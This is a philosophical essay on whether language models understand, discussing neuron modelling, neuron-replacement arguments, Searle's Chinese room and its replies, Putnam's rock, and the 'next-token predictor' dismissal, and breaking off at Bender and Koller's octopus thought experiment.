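Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report that networks of the same size predict simulated human cells less accurately than simulated rat cells. In these simulations, a human cell's dendrites can produce about 25 separate local spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's.

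Shapira and colleagues also describe human dendrites that can compute "exclusive or", which means they respond to either of two inputs but not to both. A single threshold unit can't do this, because if each input alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together push it higher still. Dendrites can compute it because their local spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink as the input gets stronger.

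However, three threshold units can compute "exclusive or" together. One fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are on, and the third fires when the first unit does but the second doesn't. So, at least in this case, using more units can make up for each unit being simpler. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studied networks built from neurons like Spieler's and found that, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, the best networks balanced the number of neurons against the complexity of each.

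The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At 600 to 900 units each, that would be roughly 10 to 14 trillion units, although many neurons are probably simpler than the one in the study. Counting each neuron as one unit therefore makes brains look much smaller than they are compared with models. But this difference in quantity doesn't show that units are the wrong kind of part for understanding. The networks in all these studies also imitated simulated neurons, and real neurons may do things the simulations leave out.

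### Timing, chemistry, feedback, learning and energy

Neurons communicate in brief spikes, whose timing can carry information, while network units pass on numbers. The difference hardly matters for at least one ability, recalling a whole memory from part of it. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (1984), Hopfield found that units with a continuous range of outputs have this ability and other collective properties of his earlier on-off units. Someone who thinks that spikes are essential to understanding would need to name something that spikes make possible and numbers don't.

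Brains also contain many types of cell, an "astounding cellular diversity" according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Chemicals such as dopamine can change how whole groups of these cells respond. The units in one layer of a language model all follow the same formula and differ only in their weights, though training can make them do very different jobs. Brain chemistry may matter more if understanding requires feeling, because drugs that alter it also alter what people experience.

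Feedback is a more promising place to look. Signals in the cortex run in both directions between regions, and *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics* cites substantial evidence that this feedback is important for how the cortex works. Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to strong connections running backwards as well as forwards. While a language model computes a token, signals go only forwards through its layers. But each new token becomes part of the input, which creates a loop through the text. The model can use this loop to write down an intermediate result and correct it a few lines later. The loop seems to be enough for some reasoning, but it may not be enough for consciousness if the neuroscientist Victor Lamme is right that conscious perception requires feedback within the brain.

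Brains and models also learn differently. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, so the change depends only on what happens at that connection. Hopfield's storage rule works this way. Developers of language models instead measure the error at the output and calculate how each weight contributed to it. Researchers disagree about whether brains do anything similar. How a system acquired an ability doesn't settle whether it has that ability, but what it can still learn is relevant. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can apply a rule someone has just explained because the explanation is part of its input, but it can't use that rule in a new conversation without some kind of stored notes.

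A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw several hundred. Krakauer and colleagues think this difference matters because they reserve "intelligence" for solving problems quickly, with few ideas and little energy. They contrast a gifted mathematician, who explains more and more with a modest set of basic ideas, with a vast collection of calculators. Using few ideas is relevant to understanding, since someone who grasps a general connection needs fewer separate facts. Energy use is less relevant, since needing more food than a colleague doesn't make a mathematician understand a proof any less.

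### Replacing neurons one at a time

Understanding may depend on neurons being alive or being made of the right material. In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied with a thought experiment. Suppose that surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old cell did. The remaining cells receive the same signals as before, so you go on talking as before. Pylyshyn argued that if the material matters, you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said, a consequence he found astonishing.

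David Chalmers later argued in a similar way that the chips would probably preserve experience. Suppose that someone whose brain consists entirely of chips experiences nothing. Then her experience either vanished suddenly, when the surgeons replaced one particular cell, or faded gradually. It is hard to believe that one cell could make all the difference. If her experience faded, halfway through she saw only a dull pink where she used to see bright red, yet she sincerely said that the red was as bright as ever. She was rational and attentive but completely wrong about her own experience, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

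The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove much. If we remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, the heap eventually disappears, even though no single removal ends it. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on how implausible it is that someone could be so wrong about her own experience. People with certain kinds of brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind, but their thinking is often impaired in other ways too, while Chalmers's patient thinks as clearly as she ever did.

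Consciousness is the only difficult case here. If understanding is an ability, the patient still has it, because she can diagnose an engine as well as she could before the operation. Her words are probably still about the same things, since she learned them in the same way and uses them for the same objects.

Searle answers that we can't know in advance what the chips would do. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he accepts that a thinking machine made of silicon might be possible but denies that running the right program would be enough. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, he writes that a program leaves out "the biologically specific powers of the brain to cause cognitive processes". He discussed the replacement case in a 1992 book. In one outcome he imagined, the patient gradually goes blind while hearing her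 own voice say, outside her control, that she can see perfectly well.

That outcome is conceivable but hard to reconcile with the set-up. If the patient notices with horror that she is going blind, something in her brain presumably registers it, yet every chip is doing exactly what the cell it replaced would have done. Searle could reply that this assumes noticing is a matter of cells and signals, which is part of what he disputes.

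Searle also compared thinking to making milk, which takes the right biological materials. Pylyshyn answered that milk is a substance, and asked whether Searle thought one could test for meaning by titrating brain tissue. A simulated pocket calculator produces correct sums, even though a simulated cow produces no milk. Abilities such as explaining and inferring seem more like the sums. It is less clear whether consciousness is more like the sums or the milk.

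Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it applies only to copies of human brains, such as the Churchlands' crowd of messengers, and a language model is not a copy of a human brain.

### The view that life is essential

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Living cells use energy to continually rebuild themselves and stay alive. On his account, a brain's most basic job is to regulate the body and keep it alive, and experience arises from that process. He also objects to the replacement argument because it assumes that we can separate what a neuron does from what it is made of. A chip that only passes on the right spikes would leave out the cell's metabolism. If it had to reproduce the metabolism too, it would have to be something close to a living cell.

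He is right that the thought experiment assumes suitable chips are possible. But he would also need to show that metabolism contributes to experience directly, rather than just keeping the cells working. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system with a great deal of feedback, so we can't tell from these examples which of these matters.

Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so on his view a machine could be very capable without experiencing anything. His argument therefore counts against the idea that language models consciously comprehend, but not against the idea that they can explain things and handle new cases.

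Other defenders of biology, such as the philosopher Evan Thompson, connect life with meaning. Thompson's example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive, so even this simple creature has a point of view from which things are good or bad. A language model has no such needs, and on this view its words mean something only to the people who read them. But the example doesn't show that every kind of meaning begins with survival, since people also talk about prime numbers and distant galaxies, which don't affect their survival. Thompson's side would answer that only creatures that already cared about something could have learned to talk about such things.

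## The Chinese room and the reply that the whole system understands

Searle uses a thought experiment called the Chinese room to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. It resembles an argument Gottfried Leibniz made in the early eighteenth century, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Leibniz asked us to imagine a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until we can walk around inside it as we would in a mill. We would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. He concluded that only something simple, with no parts, can perceive.

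A visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells releasing chemicals onto each other. Leibniz could accept that brains don't perceive, but anyone who thinks they do has to find a mistake in his argument. The mistake may be assuming that an explanation would be visible from inside. Someone walking around Hopfield's four-unit memory would see only values flipping, and would need a higher-level description, such as the overlap with the stored pattern, to recognise that the network was recalling something. Leibniz could reply, correctly, that nobody has yet found such a description for conscious experience.

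### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had general information about restaurants.

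Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all the rules just by recognising the symbols' shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

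Searle's target is a view he calls strong AI, that the right program is enough to make a computer understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, explains why the set-up is clever. We can't normally check whether another being understands, because we don't experience its mental states. But according to strong AI, what runs the program doesn't matter, so Searle can run it himself and tell whether he understands.

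Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards humans as biological machines. But he argues that a program works on the form of symbols, their syntax, while thoughts have meanings, or semantics, and that syntax alone is never enough for semantics.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, which applies the argument from parts to the room, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The other parts are the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper for his calculations.

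A simpler case makes the reply less strange. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. The person doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. If the moves are good, it is because of the program, and it is natural to say that the whole system plays chess although the person doesn't.

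Searle finds it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. He also argues against it by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and leaves the room. The man is now the entire system, and "there isn't anything in the system which isn't in him". He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

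That conclusion doesn't follow. Searle infers that something inside the man lacks an ability because the man lacks it, but parts of a person can do things the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve the equations.

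David Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle. Cole and others call this somebody a virtual mind, which the running program creates much as a games console creates a character. The same program could also answer in Korean as a second person, with different memories and no knowledge of Chinese.

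Searle had already considered two subsystems in one man. The English one, he says, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". That is all the man knows about the Chinese symbols, but the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese-speaking system knows more, so Searle's description assumes what he needs to prove. His opponents haven't proved their side either, since a second mind may be possible without existing. Harnad thinks the second mind is an ad hoc invention of a kind that could be used to defend even creationism, but he concedes that its possibility prevents Searle's argument from being a proof.

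Roger Sperry's experiments on people with split brains provide some independent evidence that one head can hold two minds. They suggest that these people may have two centres of consciousness, both of which understand at least some language. But each centre uses its own half of the brain, whereas the virtual mind would depend on calculations that the man does deliberately, one by one.

How much the man's ignorance matters depends on what understanding is. According to Harnad, the argument works only if understanding is conscious, because we are relying on the man to tell us whether he understands. Harnad accepts that we can briefly know something unconsciously, as when our fingers dial a phone number we can't recall, but not that someone could unconsciously understand a lifetime of letters. If understanding is instead an ability to infer, explain and handle new cases, the man's report doesn't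 matter, because the system in Searle's story answers any question as well as a native speaker and so has that ability.

If understanding requires symbols to be about things, the room may fail to understand because it is cut off from the world. Some critics therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the man inside would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. Jerry Fodor answers that a man passing notes may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong.

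### Does a stomach understand?

Searle also objects that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. If a system understands because it has inputs, outputs and a program in between, then his stomach, heart and liver may understand something too, since at some level of description they process information. He rejects the answer that a stomach receives food while the room receives information, because the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man either, and an observer could treat food as information.

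Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle answers that if thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people, minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes people from thermostats.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding. But a defender of the systems reply can say that understanding requires a particular kind of organisation. Georges Rey, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and on how it represents the world, and processes language, none of which a stomach does. Rey's account also excludes some systems that converse well, because it takes into account how they produce their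 answers.

Searle can add that if observers are free to interpret a stomach's states however they like, they could interpret them as drawing inferences or answering questions in Chinese. Restricting understanding to systems with the right organisation helps only if there is a fact about which objects have that organisation.

### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed number of states and rules for moving from one to the next. One example of such a program is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and amber.

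If running the right program were enough for a mind, a rock would have one, because we can define the rock's states so that it runs the program. For example, a program that alternates between states A and B might go through ABABABA in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because changing radiation and gravity always affect it. So we can define "A" as any condition the rock was in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" as any condition it was in during the other three. By this definition, the rock also went through ABABABA. The same method works for longer programs. Searle similarly claimed that his wall ran the word processor Wordstar.

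Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that running a program requires more than going through the right sequence once. The object must be one that would move from state A to state B however it had reached A. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock's later conditions might not have fitted the definition of either state. The object must also be one that would follow the program's rules for states that don't come up. For example, a computer running Wordstar would have done something different if the user had pressed another key.

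Chalmers admits that this isn't quite enough. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial attached would meet both requirements for any program that takes no input. An object that gives the right outputs can meet them for a program with input if it also has a dial and records every input. He therefore adds that a program's states should have parts, as a brain's do, and that each part should correspond to a separate region of the object and affect the others as the program specifies. An object could still meet these requirements without really running the program if every part recorded the previous state of all the parts. But with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large objects shouldn't count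 as running the program, but he hasn't found a satisfactory rule to exclude them.

A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, makes a related point more simply by replacing the rock with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and matching each number to one step of the program. The numbers clearly don't compute anything, because whoever matched them to the steps had to work out the steps first.

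Not everyone accepts that unused possibilities matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the steps of a given run of a program, which is a weaker result than Putnam's. Tim Maudlin has raised a similar doubt about consciousness. He questions whether disconnecting a part that a machine would have needed only for a different input could change what the machine experiences now. This doubt is reasonable for experience, but it is much less troubling for understanding as an ability, because abilities depend partly on what somebody would do in other circumstances. For example, a mechanic who understands an engine could have answered questions about it that nobody asked her.

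The stomach fails the same test. If the man in the story had enjoyed his hamburger and left a large tip, the answer to the question would have changed, but nothing in Searle's stomach would have changed to match.

According to Chalmers, the room contains two organisations, one in the man's brain and the other in the pattern of causes and effects among the marks on paper. The man helps to drive the second with his pencil, but that pattern is structured differently from his brain, so Chalmers expects two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, takes the possibility that one object could have several minds as a reason to doubt that the right computational organisation is enough for a mind.

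### Water pipes, a billion people and a gymnasium

Schank's program didn't resemble a brain, so some critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining the man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also rejects the idea that they understand it together, arguing that the man could do all the firings in his imagination and still not understand Chinese.

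The water-pipe version of the argument relies much more on intuition than the original. The man contributes almost nothing to producing the answers, so his ignorance tells us little about whether the system understands. The argument then rests on the feeling that plumbing can't understand, which is similar to the intuition behind Leibniz's mill.

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, published in 1978, had already described something larger. He was attacking functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. Imagine a table that lists what you would do and what state you would go into next, for every combination of state and input. A billion people in China each take charge of one entry. Satellites display a letter for the current state, and radios connect everyone to an artificial body. One citizen's only job might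 be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the population would have your functional organisation. (Many retellings give each person the job of one neuron instead.)

Block doubts that this system would feel anything. He isn't persuaded by the objection that it would be too slow, because we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. A better objection is that it would be too large. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports the Churchlands' answer that a table adequate to the mind's complexity would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. The number is so high because the table lists whole states, and even 100 million on-off switches have about that many possible combinations. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about a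 group that large.

Block concedes that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd does. But we know that we have both brains and experiences, so we can dismiss the doubt about brains, though not the one about the crowd. He also argues that if the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that its designers made it to mimic our screams, not that it is in pain. That argument weakens the evidence for experience in the crowd but doesn't show that the crowd has no experiences.

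Cole tried to prompt the opposite intuition by supposing that each of his neurons is conscious. Such neurons would know all about the chemicals they release and receive, but they would not believe that together they produce somebody who understands English, and they would be wrong. The man in the room may be similarly wrong if he denies that the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle proposed the Chinese gym, in which a crowd of people act as a neural network, in response to the idea that networks escape his argument. He points out that an ordinary computer can calculate anything that a network can, one step at a time. The man in the room could therefore do all the gym's work alone, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If the original argument succeeds, it also applies to networks, including language models.

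Searle then considers whether understanding might emerge from the size and complexity of a big enough gym. He accepts that it might, but says that "it has nothing to do with computation". Any mental features would have to come from the physical crowd, not from the program it carries out. This concession is important because it means his argument can't show that a large and complex machine has no understanding, only that its program wouldn't be sufficient to produce it.

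### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that he has shown that syntax can never be enough for semantics. To show the gap in his argument, they imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, which according to Maxwell produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that electricity and magnetism can't be enough for light.

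The magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but they are invisible because it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. The Churchlands argue that one slow example can't show whether symbol manipulation could amount to understanding, especially when we know so little about how meaning arises.

Searle replies that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and symbols, considered only as symbols, don't. He adds that symbols have no meaning of their own. In the room, he could decide that they stand for chess moves, and someone at the window could take them for stock-market predictions.

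Searle is right about symbols in the abstract, but a running program is a physical process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers has parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntax, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The chess interpretation is also harder to maintain than Searle suggests. With a fixed translation from symbols to moves, a conversation about hamburgers would almost certainly produce illegal moves. If he can change the translation as needed, he is doing what Putnam did with the rock. The interpretations therefore aren't equally good, though this doesn't show that the Chinese one is correct.

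The Churchlands had practical reasons to expect more of networks than of programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet rule-based programs took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects. The more knowledge these programs stored, the harder it became to find the relevant piece. In a purpose-built network, all the units in a layer work at the same time. Its knowledge is spread over the weights, where it is quickly available, and losing a few connections does little harm.

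The Churchlands' expectation about performance has proved correct. Language models are networks, and they bring relevant background knowledge to a story far more flexibly than Schank's programs did. The Churchlands thought such advantages also made artificial thought more likely, while Searle saw them as advantages for simulating thought.

### Searle is an emergentist too

Searle does accept emergence for brains. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he calls consciousness a "higher-level or emergent property of the brain" (quoted in Robinson, 2023, *Searle and Subjectivity*). He compares it with the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has. He says that individual neurons aren't conscious, although parts of the brain made of them are. He calls this position biological naturalism.

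So Searle accepts that a whole can understand although none of its parts does. He disagrees with his functionalist critics about what understanding emerges from. They say it emerges from organisation, whatever the parts are made of, while he says it emerges from the brain's causal powers, meaning its physical ability to produce mental states. His example is thirst. A substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, which causes at least some kinds of thirst, but a program that models this process doesn't get thirsty.

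Searle thinks something without neurons could understand, as long as it had powers equivalent to those that produce understanding in the brain. He compares this to an electric car, which needs at least as much power as a petrol car to go as fast but doesn't have to burn anything. We know what power a car needs, whereas Searle can't say which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

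Searle's comparison with water gives him some support, because a simulation of water isn't wet, but it doesn't settle the matter. Mercury contains no water molecules, yet it is liquid too, because its atoms also move past one another while staying close together. Liquids share a way in which their parts interact, and that sounds rather like organisation. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, asks whether the mind is related to the brain as liquidity is to molecules at all. We can explain why water is liquid by describing how its molecules move, but nobody can yet explain experience in the same way. If Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, nobody will ever be able to explain it from the physical facts alone.

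Searle's view also creates a puzzle about evolution. He allows that a system could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything. Natural selection depends on behaviour, so it couldn't have favoured understanding over a perfect imitation. He could answer that evolution had to work with cells, in which the processes that produce the behaviour also produce understanding. That is possible, but then understanding itself gave our ancestors no advantage that an imitation would have lacked.

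### Putting a language model in the room

Critics could dismiss the Chinese room as science fiction until chatbots became fluent. In 2001, Robert Damper still called a program that converses like a native speaker far beyond the technology of the day. The success of chatbots doesn't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers would be perfect.

The rule book has changed most. A man running a language model by hand would look up a list of numbers for each token, then multiply and add. He would have no rule for what to do with the symbol for "hamburger". For a model that uses 100 billion weights at every step, one token would take him about 100 billion multiplications, or more than 3,000 years at one a second without sleep. If he noticed no understanding while doing this, that would be weak evidence that the system as a whole lacks it.

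Searle said that any meaning in a computer exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. This was plausible for Schank's program, since the programmers wrote the restaurant script and chose what each symbol stood for. Nobody chose what most of the numbers inside a language model stand for, because they result from training. If some of them do stand for things, it must be because of how training shaped them and what they do in the model. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state has real content only if it has the right history, such as one of learning. He denied that adding machines literally add, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his account could allow for real content in artificial systems that learn. Searle would still say that the symbols in such systems mean nothing to the systems themselves.

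Training also makes Block's point about mimicry more pressing. Language models learn from human writing, so a model that talks about its feelings or understanding may only be imitating how people talk. In a 2024 example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle, it replied that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense".

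## "It only predicts the next word": does a low-level description rule out understanding?

Searle's argument is about programs in general. A more common dismissal, that language models only predict the next word, is about these models in particular. It usually comes as a remark rather than an argument, but we can write out the premises it needs:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next word understands anything.
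3. So a language model doesn't understand anything.

The argument looks better than it is because each premise is plausible on a different reading of "only". If "only" means that everything the model puts out is a set of probabilities for the next word, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is doubtful, since predicting the next word of a physics textbook might take some understanding of physics. If "only" means that the model does nothing that would count as inferring or explaining, premise 2 is plausible, but people disagree about premise 1.

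### Mechanism, training task and data

People tend to conflate three versions of this dismissal. "It only multiplies matrices" describes the mechanism, "it only predicts the next token" describes the training task, and "it only knows the statistics of text" describes the data. The objection about mechanism works only if no arrangement of multiplications could amount to understanding. The objection about the training task works only if training can't produce abilities beyond that task. The objection about data is the most promising, because text might lack something that understanding requires.

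Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who wants to know what a model "really" does would stop at predicting tokens, since that prediction is itself only arithmetic. They answer that developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens, so predicting tokens is its purpose. But developers then adjust the model again until it answers questions and gives advice, so by the same standard those are its purposes too.

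They compare chatbots with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that its makers ever changed it for that purpose, so the three philosophers say it is still just a water displacer. A chatbot is like Play-Doh because developers reworked it for its new use. This is a fair answer to the claim that a chatbot's only function is to predict words. It doesn't show that a chatbot understands, though, because a cookery book also has the function of giving advice, without understanding it.

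Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's argument about explanation is more useful. One model could be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The baseball model could tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but would not be very good at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that description can't explain why they differ. They see the same weakness in the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they belong to, and biologists can't make sense of this without looking at the genome as well.

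### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call one version of the dismissal the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that, because developers pretrain models to predict tokens, the models do nothing else and so can't have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. Millière and Buckner object that this leaves out the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and that it treats the task that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

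The mistake about further training is easier to see but matters less, because a critic can reply that a chatbot still produces one token at a time, however its developers trained it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes this reply about GPT-5.1. The model's "reasoning" feature works by writing out more tokens, so on this view it is still a token-completion model. That correctly describes the output, but a novelist at a keyboard also produces one letter at a time, and we can't tell from this how much thought went into the letters.

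Treating the training task as a complete description of the model is the more serious error. The task doesn't specify how the model performs it, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on next-word prediction can produce surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that complicated subsidiary goals can develop from a simple one, much as someone who only wants to win at chess ends up caring about pawn structure.

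Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that models need semantics to predict words they haven't memorised. Someone who knows Shakespeare's sonnets by heart can complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____" with "viewest" from memory. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need another way to guess. But it may not follow that they need semantics. A model could get the "-est" from grammar and the verb from the fact that "mirror", "face" and "view" often occur together. Because its memory is limited, the model must have found regularities of some kind, but whether these constitute understanding depends on which ones it found.

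### When does one explanation replace another?

A critic may admit that a model could understand but still say that we have no reason to think it does, because a low-level explanation already accounts for all its behavior. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. A low-level explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if it is the better explanation and the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

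Low-level and high-level explanations of the same behavior are often compatible. You reached for the glass because you were thirsty, and also because certain neurons fired. Most people accept both explanations. In the same way, a model might reach an answer by multiplying matrices and also by reasoning, if those multiplications are how it reasons.

The training task may not rule out a mental explanation either. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logic problem, or at least find the answer some other way. Predicting the next token of almost any text involves a huge number of tasks, and some of them are reasoning tasks. So the fact that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. It may have failed to learn to reason, but showing that would take separate evidence.

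When two explanations do compete, critics usually prefer the low-level one because it is simpler. Simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are equally good in other respects, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that they are. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can keep track of what people believe, we should expect it to do well on other stories about mistaken beliefs. Saying that it predicts the next token gives us no reason to expect this, because that description fits right and wrong answers equally well, just as "matter in motion" fits anything a person might do.

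The comparison is a little unfair to critics, who can give a more informative explanation, that the model matches superficial patterns in the wording. If so, small changes to the story should make it fail, and sometimes they do. But this is a claim about how the model predicts tokens, so critics need evidence for it beyond the fact that the model predicts tokens.

The critics' argument works better for reports of experience, since a chatbot that says it is in pain may only be imitating human writing. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that imitation plausibly explains such a report in full, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the chatbot feels something. The argument is stronger here because we can test a model's claim that it can do long division by giving it a problem, but we have no comparable test for its claim to be in pain.

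### The parity objection

Some philosophers think that neural and psychological explanations of human behavior do compete. If the firing of neurons is enough to make your arm reach for a drink, they argue, then your thirst plays no part in causing the movement. But anyone who uses this argument against language models has to apply it to people as well.

The parity objection is that if "it only multiplies matrices" shows that a model doesn't understand, then "it only moves ions across membranes" shows that a brain doesn't produce understanding either. People do understand things, so the reasoning must be flawed. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), a blog post about dismissals of AI on social media, argues that calling you "a wet bag of atoms" is accurate but useless, because it leaves out everything interesting about you.

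The objection can also be made about the training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares a model's training with the processes that shaped the human brain. Evolution favoured genes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet monks use their evolved brains to choose celibacy. Nor does it follow from our evolutionary history that you think about reproduction while doing a maths problem, or that you aren't really doing maths.

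Alexander admits that this analogy is slightly off. Evolution is more like the companies that design AI models for profit. Next-token prediction is more like learning within a lifetime, at least if the theory of predictive coding is right. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child might learn to add partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once she has learned how, she is simply adding.

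If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, we would lose the close comparison but could keep the one with evolution. The evolution comparison still shows that a process can select for one thing and produce something that works by quite different means. It doesn't show what next-token prediction has produced, because evolution has produced organisms without brains, such as mushrooms, as well as organisms with them.

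A critic can answer the parity objection in two ways. One is to accept that brains don't give rise to understanding either. The philosopher Paul Churchland took a similar position on beliefs and desires in 1981, arguing that neuroscience would eventually replace our everyday talk of them. This answer is consistent, but it makes the dismissal pointless, because a lack of understanding hardly counts against language models if people lack it too.

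The other response is to name a relevant difference between brains and models. Most serious critics do this, and their argument then no longer depends on the low-level description. If chatbots don't understand because they have never touched anything, it hardly matters that they predict words, since a robot that predicted words and also touched things might understand.

### An octopus on the cable

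Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), published in 2020, is the best-known attempt to name a difference. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, and that we can know this "a priori", or without testing the system.

They illustrate the argument with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and listens until it can predict how each person will reply. It then starts answering in place of one of them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it, the deception works for small talk but fails when the other islander is facing a bear and asks for help.

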